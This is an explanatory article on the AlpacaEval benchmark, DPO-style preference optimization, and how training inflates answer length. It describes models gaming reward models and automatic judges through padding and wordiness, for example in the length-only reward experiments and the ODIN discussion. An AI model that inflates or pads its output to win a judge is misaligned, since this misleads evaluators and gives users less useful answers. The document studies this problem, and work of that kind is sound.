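# Hill-climbing on AlpacaEval in open preference-optimization research

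## What AlpacaEval measures and how preference optimization works

AlpacaEval is an automatic test for language models that follow instructions. The tested model answers 805 fixed instructions, and a second language model (the judge) compares each answer with a baseline model's answer to the same instruction. The tested model's score, called the win rate, is the judge's average preference for its answers. Xuechen Li, Tianyi Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University released *AlpacaEval* in 2023 with a public leaderboard.

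Preference optimization is a family of methods that train a model on pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. From 2023 on, researchers who published their code, data and model weights used the AlpacaEval win rate as their main measure of progress on these methods. They reported large gains, and their models' answers often grew longer as well. To judge what these gains are worth, readers need to know what the test computes, what the training changes in a model, and which human votes the test is meant to approximate.

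### From 805 instructions to a win rate

The instructions come from five older collections (self-instruct, Open Assistant, Vicuna, Koala and hh-rlhf). Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe them as a set that represents what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. Many are short general questions, such as how the US states got their names. Scoring a model takes four steps:

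1. The tested model writes one answer to each instruction.
2. The software pairs that answer with the baseline model's stored answer to the same instruction.
3. The judge reads the instruction and both answers, in random order because judges tend to favor whichever answer comes first, and returns a preference between 0 and 1 for the tested model's answer.
4. The software averages the 805 preferences and multiplies by 100.

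In symbols, with $z_m$ for the tested model's answer to instruction $x$, $z_b$ for the baseline's answer and $f$ for the judge's preference:

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

The raw win rate is exactly 50 when a model is compared with itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30 into 70. Since March 2024 the leaderboard has ranked models by the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts the raw win rate for differences in answer length.

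The test has two versions, and their scores are not comparable. Version 1 used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. Capable models soon scored near the top of its scale. Version 2 became the default on January 3, 2024, according to the copy of the project's documentation in *alpaca_eval*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. It uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. The maintainers also shortened the judge's reply to a single token (a word or piece of a word) and now calculate the preference from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the possible tokens. A narrow preference might therefore count as 0.55, whereas version 1 would have recorded a full win.

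| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Preference per instruction | win, loss or tie | probability between 0 and 1 |
| Raw win rate of GPT-4 | 95.3 | 23.6 |
| Raw win rate of Alpaca 7B | 26.5 | 2.6 |

"GPT-4 Turbo" here means the snapshot gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI shut down on March 26, 2026, according to its list of retired models, *Deprecations*. Anyone scoring a new model now has to use a different judge, so the result will not be exactly comparable with scores published between 2024 and early 2026.

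The maintainers report in the *AlpacaEval* documentation that a run of version 2 costs less than 10 dollars and takes less than three minutes. When the same group hired crowd workers for such comparisons, 1,000 judgments cost 300 dollars and required about ten hours of work. The GPT-4 judge in version 1 made 1,000 judgments for 13.60 dollars.

To check the automatic judge against people, the maintainers collected four human labels for each of about 650 instructions. The version 1 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human against the majority of the other three and 62.2% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. On single pairs, then, both judges and people are noisy, and much of what they agree on correlates with length. Whole models are easier to rank than single answers. Across 22 models, win rates from the version 1 judge had a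 correlation of 0.94 with win rates from human labels. Averaging over 805 instructions cancels random errors but not errors that always go in the same direction.

The maintainers recommend AlpacaEval as a quick stand-in for human evaluation of simple instructions, "e.g., during model development". They advise against using it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, because the instructions may not represent advanced use, automatic judges may favor style over factual accuracy, and the test does not measure the harm a model could do. The leaderboard also relied largely on self-reported results. Anyone could submit a model's answers and scores through the project's code repository, and the maintainers offered to rerun the evaluation only for models in the top five.

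### Preference pairs, reward models and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). People or a stronger model can supply the labels. The older way to learn from such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers and adds two stages.

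The first stage trains a reward model, which assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to any answer. To connect these numbers with the observed preferences, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance that the first answer wins, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

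In the second stage the language model itself learns to produce answers with high reward, under a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathbb{D}_{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy made before training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble its training data. If the language model's answers are too different from that data, bad text can receive high rewards.

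Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) merges the two stages into one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known fact about the penalized objective: its best solution has a closed form. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving this relation for the reward gives

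$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of two language models:

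$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat{r}_w - \hat{r}_l)\big], \qquad \hat{r}_i = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y_i \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\hat{r}_w$ acts as an implicit reward for the preferred answer and $\hat{r}_l$ as one for the rejected answer. Each takes the answer's log-probability under the model being trained, subtracts its log-probability under the starting model, and multiplies the difference by $\beta$. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two rewards into the probability that the preferred answer is chosen over the rejected one, and the loss falls as that probability rises.

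At the start of training the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards now differ by about 0.14, the winning probability is 53.5%, and the loss drops to 0.626. With a $\beta$ of 1, the same change would give a winning probability of 80%. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the model has to move away from the reference model to fit the data. The KL penalty now acts implicitly through the reference model instead of appearing as a separate term, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

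Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, more strongly for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model can degenerate. The loss does not encode why $y_w$ was preferred, so if the preferred answers in a dataset are more accurate, better organized and longer, the model can learn any of these differences.

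DPO needs no reinforcement learning and no sampling of new answers during training, which made preference training practical for small groups. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls DPO and the methods that followed it "direct alignment algorithms". Many of those methods, including IPO, KTO, ORPO, R-DPO and SimPO, are DPO variants that keep the preference data and change the loss.

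### The usual open recipe

Most open work needed preference data that didn't require paid annotators, and *UltraFeedback* provided it. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, and collected an answer from each. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Researchers turn these scores into pairs by taking a higher-scoring answer as $y_w$ and a lower-scoring one as $y_l$.

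Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, lay out the two set-ups that became common. In the "Base" set-up, a raw model such as Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B first learns to imitate chat conversations from a public dataset and then trains on the UltraFeedback pairs as they are. Every step is open to inspection. The "Instruct" set-up starts from a finished chat model, such as Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose earlier training the developer has not fully disclosed. Here the researchers keep only the UltraFeedback prompts and make new pairs:

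1. The model writes five answers to each prompt, at a sampling temperature of 0.8 (a setting that makes the answers vary).
2. A reward model called PairRM scores the five.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring one $y_l$.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO or one of its variants.

The new pairs let the model learn from the kind of answers it writes. Meng and colleagues ran the procedure once, whereas iterative training repeats it, with the improved model writing the next batch of answers. In later experiments, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and their scores rose considerably.

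DPO's loss doesn't use a reward model, but the recipe still uses one, PairRM or ArmoRM, to label the data, so the trained model will produce more of whatever that reward model ranks highly. In the Base set-up, GPT-4 labeled the training data and a close relative of GPT-4 judges the test, so the labels and the test scores aren't independent. The public ranking, Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, warned that GPT-4 may favor models tuned on its outputs and models that write longer answers.

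### Chatbot Arena and the other automatic tests

An automatic judge is useful to the extent that it predicts what people prefer. For chat models, the main public record of people's preferences is Chatbot Arena, a website introduced in May 2023 (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, votes for the better one or declares a tie, and then learns the models' names. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

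The votes become a ranking through the Bradley–Terry model again, this time with whole models in the place of single answers. Each model gets the score that best explains its wins and losses, and a tie counts as half of each. The operators rescale the scores to look like Elo ratings in chess, a step that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls "purely cosmetic". On this scale, the expected win rate of model A over model B follows from the difference between their scores $R_A$ and $R_B$ by the standard Elo formula, which the blog post *you dont know lmsys* writes out:

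$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 10 points means an expected win rate of 51.4%, which few users would notice. A lead of 100 points means 64%. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update from late 2023 gave GPT-4 Turbo a score of 1217 and Zephyr 7B, a small open model, 1045. The 172-point gap implies that voters would prefer GPT-4 Turbo about 73% of the time. The formula helps in reading AlpacaEval results because it expresses human votes in the same unit, a win rate against a named opponent. Dubois and colleagues treat the Arena as a "silver standard", meaning that it is the largest public source of human judgments but still has biases.

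Most papers report two other automatic tests alongside AlpacaEval. MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard, from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024), has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to these prompts with those of an older GPT-4.

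### Why the score became a development target

Someone developing a training method has to compare many models that differ in small ways. SimPO, for example, has two main settings, and trying four values of each produces 16 trained models. AlpacaEval can score all of them in less than an hour for under 160 dollars. In the Arena, a model received about 8,000 votes on average, so the same comparison would need about 128,000 votes. The site collected between 1,000 and 2,000 votes a day in early 2024, so this would take all of its traffic for two to four months. Dubois and colleagues say that live human evaluation costs too much for the Arena to be used in model development.

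Older multiple-choice tests of knowledge were also cheap to run, but Zheng and colleagues observed that they could hardly distinguish a chat model from the base model it was built on, although users strongly preferred the chat model. They also found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on their questions more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other, which gave researchers a reason to trust it as a judge. MT-Bench cost no more than AlpacaEval but was too coarse to compare similar models. In a test of 20 leading models, Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench could separate 22.6% of model pairs with statistical confidence, compared with 83.2% for the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval.

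The Stanford group built AlpacaEval as a development metric for Alpaca and for AlpacaFarm, its simulator of learning from human feedback. Researchers could also gain public recognition through the leaderboard. A university group could train a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, submit its answers, and see the model on the same list as GPT-4 and Claude. A higher score was easy to report in an abstract and for the next group to try to beat.

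Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing methods, data or settings and keeping whatever raises one score. It does not require training on the 805 instructions or the judge's verdicts. Choosing the best of 16 models by win rate is enough to favor models that suit the judge, and a research field makes the same kind of choice on a larger scale when it publishes the methods with the highest win rates.

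The risk here is Goodhart's law, which says that once people optimize a measure, its link to what it stands for tends to weaken. Dubois and colleagues describe how that can happen with an automatic judge. If longer answers are currently often better, a judge that favors length will predict human preferences fairly well, and its mistakes will be hard to notice. Once developers select for high scores from that judge, they also select for length that adds nothing, and length stops being a good sign of quality.

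## Why preference training makes answers longer

Models usually write longer answers after preference training. Studies from 2023 and 2024 traced this growth to raters' tendency to pick the longer of two answers, which makes the preferred answers in a dataset longer on average than the rejected ones. A reward model fitted to such pairs, or the implicit reward in DPO, then tends to score longer answers higher. The language model gets more reward for writing more, and its answers often become much longer than those in its training data. AlpacaEval's judge also tends to favor longer answers, so the added length raises the raw win rate.

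### From raters' choices to reward models

People and automatic judges both moderately prefer longer answers. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the paper on the Stanford simulator, human raters chose the longer of two outputs 62% of the time, and the simulated judges did so 64% of the time. Human raters also favored outputs with lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the simulated judges.

When a judge prefers longer answers, training on its labels teaches the model to write longer ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared a model trained on preference pairs labeled by GPT-4o with one trained on pairs labeled by a rule based on the size of the model that wrote each answer. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer.

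In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced length bias from the data to the finished model in three settings. WebGPT has questions that call for long answers, with preferences labeled by human raters. Stack has technical questions from StackExchange, where upvotes determine the preferred answer. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under a prompt that made it less helpful. Always picking the longer answer selects the preferred one 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

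The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on these pairs depended on length much more than you would expect from those percentages. Among eight answers to the same prompt, reward correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model identified the preferred answer in only 61.5% of held-out pairs.

Researchers tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair over several passes through the data to find out how a slight imbalance toward longer preferred answers becomes a strong correlation between length and reward. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so the model had learned little from them. The pairs it became confident about were mostly ones in which the longer answer was preferred, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. When labels are noisy, length is one of the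 few features that a reward model can easily learn.

Removing the length imbalance from the data only partly helped. After the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced, the correlation on WebGPT disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. A reward model for harmlessness showed a correlation of about −0.3, and training against it did not lengthen answers. Short replies, such as refusals, are often harmless, so the direction of the effect depends on what the raters reward.

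### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next trained Llama 7B models against these reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Both rewards and answer lengths rose. To find how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. Any gain within a bucket must come from something other than length.

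| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain that remains at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

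On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from the shift to longer answers. This estimate is somewhat fragile because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length buckets contained both. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, 15.1% of the gain remained when answers of equal length were compared. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they could not get much longer.

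The last row of the table comes from a simpler experiment. The researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length-only reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, with $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges, the forerunners of AlpacaEval, then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. In all three settings, the length-only reward produced win rates within two points of those from learned reward models. Such a win rate therefore cannot show whether a reward model has learned anything beyond length.

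Extra words alone did not explain the result, though. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rate was 48% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 52% on RLCD. On WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens, while the model trained for length won more often with an average of 118. Removing the KL penalty also lowered the win rate of length-only training, to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages padding such as repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

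They also tried to stop answers from getting longer by strengthening the KL penalty, subtracting a length penalty, leaving out long outputs and rescaling the reward. Several of these runs failed to learn, and the rest still produced longer answers than the starting model. Balancing the Stack data by length worked better. Answers shrank from 203 to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. So preference training can improve a model without lengthening its answers, at least where the data contain other signals that a reward model can learn.

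### DPO goes beyond the lengths in its data

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that it would have the same problem. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested it on two datasets with human labels: HH, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, and TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones in both, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in HH and 37.9 versus 35.2 in TL;DR. After DPO, a Pythia 2.8B model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference model, gave longer answers.

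In the same study, DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained model had written itself. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the model gets no labels marking its new, much longer answers as worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) repeated the measurement on Pythia models of three sizes. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models. It also explained more when training kept a model close to its reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on the simplest features in the data.

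Park and colleagues proposed a remedy, R-DPO, which subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the price per token. The derivation then runs as it does for DPO. With $\hat{r}_w$ and $\hat{r}_l$ again for DPO's implicit rewards, the loss gains one term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R\text{-}DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\hat{r}_w - \hat{r}_l + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

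Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The new term adds 1 inside $\sigma$, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of winning before any training. Because length already accounts for much of the label, the pair's weight in the first update drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred therefore have more influence on training.

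The penalty brought average lengths much closer to the starting model's. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data. At a given $\beta$, the win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. The headline gains, close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR, come from comparing R-DPO with ordinary DPO runs that wrote answers of similar length because a high $\beta$ had kept them near the reference model. A length penalty therefore shortens answers with less loss of quality than a high $\beta$ does.

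Training on HH supports this reading. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but its answers kept getting longer. The R-DPO run improved steadily for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

R-DPO has had a mixed record since. In Park and colleagues' own test on UltraFeedback with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it made little difference. Answers were 269 tokens long instead of 276, and the MT-Bench score was 6.50 instead of 6.48. In their scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues found that the penalty does not prevent over-optimization, in which quality falls as training moves the model further from its reference. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), R-DPO shortened answers only a little when training ran for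 several rounds.

The penalty can also overcorrect. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained models on labels from 227 human annotators. DPO added 96 tokens to the answers of a 0.5B model and 68 to those of an 8B model. R-DPO removed 77% and 89% of that growth, respectively, but its implicit reward tended to be higher for the shorter answer. When $\alpha$ was raised to 0.02, answers collapsed to 138 tokens.

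### Why DPO's loss is sensitive to length

Biased labels are one cause of the growth. The form of DPO's loss adds to it. A language model produces an answer token by token, and the answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

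If training makes every token in a 300-token answer and a 100-token answer about 2% more likely, each token's log-probability rises by about 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the longer answer's implicit reward is then about 0.6 and the shorter one's is about 0.2, even though the increase per token is the same.

If the long answer is preferred, its winning probability rises from 50% to 60%, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. If the short answer is preferred, the loss rises to 0.913. In a dataset where the longer answer wins 60% of such pairs, the average loss falls to 0.673, so training pushes the model toward this change even though it has nothing to do with quality. If longer and shorter answers win equally often, the average loss rises to 0.713, and training pushes the model away from the change. The imbalance in the labels determines the direction, and the effect grows with the gap in length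 because the reward is summed over tokens. Averaging over tokens, as SimPO does, would give both answers the same reward.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of the sum directly. The researchers drew two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was longer and one in which it was shorter, and trained the same 13B model on each set with DPO. The starting model averaged 49.7 on five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Training raised the average to 51.0 when the preferred answers were longer and lowered it to 40.6 when they were shorter.

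Most of the collapse must have come from DPO's sum rather than from possibly worse labels in the pairs with shorter winners. The researchers' own method, SamPO, scored 49.7 on the same pairs, and only the loss had changed. SamPO computes the implicit rewards from an equal number of randomly chosen tokens in each answer.

With the full dataset, DPO lengthened this model's answers to AlpacaEval's instructions from 262 to 372 tokens. Its raw win rate doubled from 5.1 to 10.7, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 10.0 to 15.0. SamPO's answers were shorter than DPO's, at 339 tokens, and its length-controlled win rate was higher, at 17.6. But SamPO does not reliably shorten answers. In tests by Ferrara and colleagues, its answers were longer than DPO's at both model sizes.

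### Length-desensitized DPO

In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) give another explanation for DPO's sensitivity to length and a method, LD-DPO, that reduces it. A long answer has a lower total probability than a short one because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one. Liu and colleagues show that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely answer. They argue that if the preferred answer is longer, training mostly makes it more likely. If the rejected answer is longer, training mostly makes that answer less likely, which doesn't necessarily help the short one, so over many pairs only long answers gain probability.

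The argument depends on measuring change in raw probabilities. DPO's loss works with logarithms, and its slope with respect to the two log-probabilities is equal in size. The sum over tokens is therefore the safer explanation, and LD-DPO acts on that sum. It takes the length $l_p$ of the shorter answer and gives every token of the longer answer beyond that point a reduced weight $\alpha$ (a different quantity from R-DPO's $\alpha$):

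$$\log \hat{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{l_p} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i=l_p+1}^{l} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO, and when $\alpha$ is 0, the extra tokens are ignored. In the example above, applying an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to both models' probabilities would make the 300-token answer count as 200 tokens and cut the spurious lead from 0.4 to 0.2.

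Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled (LC) win rates and average answer lengths on AlpacaEval for two of them.

| | Llama 2 13B Chat: LC win rate | Tokens | Llama 3 8B Instruct: LC win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.5 | 452 | 38.3 | 326 |
| DPO | 25.5 | 487 | 40.2 | 393 |
| R-DPO | 26.3 | 461 | 41.1 | 318 |
| SamPO | 26.1 | 484 | 40.8 | 368 |
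| LD-DPO | 28.2 | 449 | 44.0 | 308 |

LD-DPO had the highest LC win rate in all six settings, and its answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's. In the Llama 2 chat setting, DPO gained two points over the starting model and made answers 35 tokens longer, whereas LD-DPO gained almost five points without making them longer.

The size of LD-DPO's lead over the other methods is less certain, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ and identified the best one for each model from its test results, but they list only one setting for each competing method. They therefore used AlpacaEval as a development target too.

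How much DPO lengthens answers also varies between studies. Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers grew from 326 to 393 tokens here, but when Lu and colleagues trained the same model on UltraFeedback, their length barely changed (421 tokens before, 422 after). They attribute this to the extensive preference training Meta had already given the model.

### Whether length is a fault or a merit

Longer answers often contain more useful information, but all these remedies are based on the assumption that at least some of the added length is worthless. In one WebGPT example from Singhal and colleagues, the model was asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. The starting model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, but it added a paragraph of padding about glass, cups, salt and sand that made up most of the answer.

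People also prefer detailed answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to the baseline's 61.6% of the time when it answered AlpacaEval's instructions in detail, but only 10.8% of the time when it answered concisely. The LD-DPO experiments suggest that training benefits from some of this preference. Llama 3 8B Instruct performed best with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and worse when the extra tokens counted for less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the additional text carries information about what people want.

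*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. For example, a small model that Lu and colleagues trained with SimPO on HH averaged fewer than 15 tokens per answer, and it replied "Sure!" where the preferred answer in the data offered to send the links. GPT-4 still preferred this model's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so an automatic judge can miss excessive brevity as well as padding.

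*ODIN*, a paper on length exploitation in RLHF, notes that well-formatted, wordy but less helpful answers often deceive both human evaluators and language models. Park and colleagues give an example of how such wordiness can look. When asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck, their DPO model suggested buying the driver's manual on Amazon and ended with a remark about plastic packaging. Human approval of long answers is therefore weak evidence that the length itself made them more helpful.

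Ferrara and colleagues prove that if all annotators favor longer answers to the same degree, preference labels alone cannot show whether length has real value or the annotators share a bias, because the votes would be identical in both cases. Researchers then have to decide how much length a model should keep, or use other evidence.

Such evidence is hard to collect because quality and length usually rise together. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated answers at three intended levels of quality, and the better answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. They later lengthened the weaker answer in some pairs and had annotators judge those pairs again. This did not isolate length either, because rewriting an answer to a target length can also change its quality.

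*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a narrower standard for reward models. Length may matter in general, but it should not change the reward when answers are equally correct. The paper tests this standard on school mathematics, where an answer can be padded or compressed and stay correct, and finds that some recent reward models penalize wordiness. The standard is much harder to apply to AlpacaEval because many of its instructions are open-ended.

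## Iterative and self-rewarding training on the raw leaderboard, early 2024

The AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard ranked models by raw win rate until March 2024. Before then, three models that had gone through repeated rounds of preference training passed at least one version of GPT-4 on it. One had 70 billion parameters and graded its own training data. The other two had 7 billion and learned from the rankings of PairRM, a small reward model. A single round of DPO tends to lengthen answers, and these recipes ran DPO or a variant two or three times, each time starting from the previous round's model.

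### A model that grades its own answers

A reward model that researchers train once and then freeze cannot improve while the language model does. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to remove this limit by using one model both to write answers and to grade them. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and proceeded as follows:

1. The model learns to follow instructions from 3,200 highly ranked answers in Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. It learns to grade from another 1,630 examples, each with an answer, a short justification and a score. An earlier model wrote these justifications and scores, and the researchers kept the ones whose order matched the human ranking.
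2. A separate model, Llama 2 Chat 70B, writes new instructions in the style of the seed data.
3. The model in training writes four answers to each new instruction.
4. The same model grades each answer three times, and the software averages the scores.
5. The highest-scoring answer becomes $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring one $y_l$. If the two scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
6. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, and the next round begins at step 2.

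The grading prompt scores an answer by adding up to five points. The first is for relevance, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, the third for usefully answering its basic elements, the fourth for a direct, comprehensive and well-organized reply in the manner of an AI assistant, and the fifth for expert, tailored content with nothing extraneous. With a model that had not yet been trained to grade, scores from this prompt matched the human ranking of two answers 65.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a prompt that described the five grades as multiple-choice categories.

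Yuan and colleagues count the model from step 1 as iteration 1, so their three iterations include only two rounds of DPO, on 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

| | Iteration 1 (seed data only) | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, overall | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, math, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
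| Agreement with human order of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |

Iteration 3 finished ahead of Claude 2 (17.19), Gemini Pro (16.85) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76), and just behind the March 2023 version (22.07). It also beat Llama 2 Chat 70B (13.87), which Meta trained from the same base model with more than a million human annotations. As the win rate doubled, the answers became 2.3 times as long.

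Other measures changed much less. The model's grading improved by three percentage points over the two DPO rounds, whereas the seed examples alone had raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%. Scores on science questions and school mathematics fell somewhat. On AlpacaEval, performance on mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

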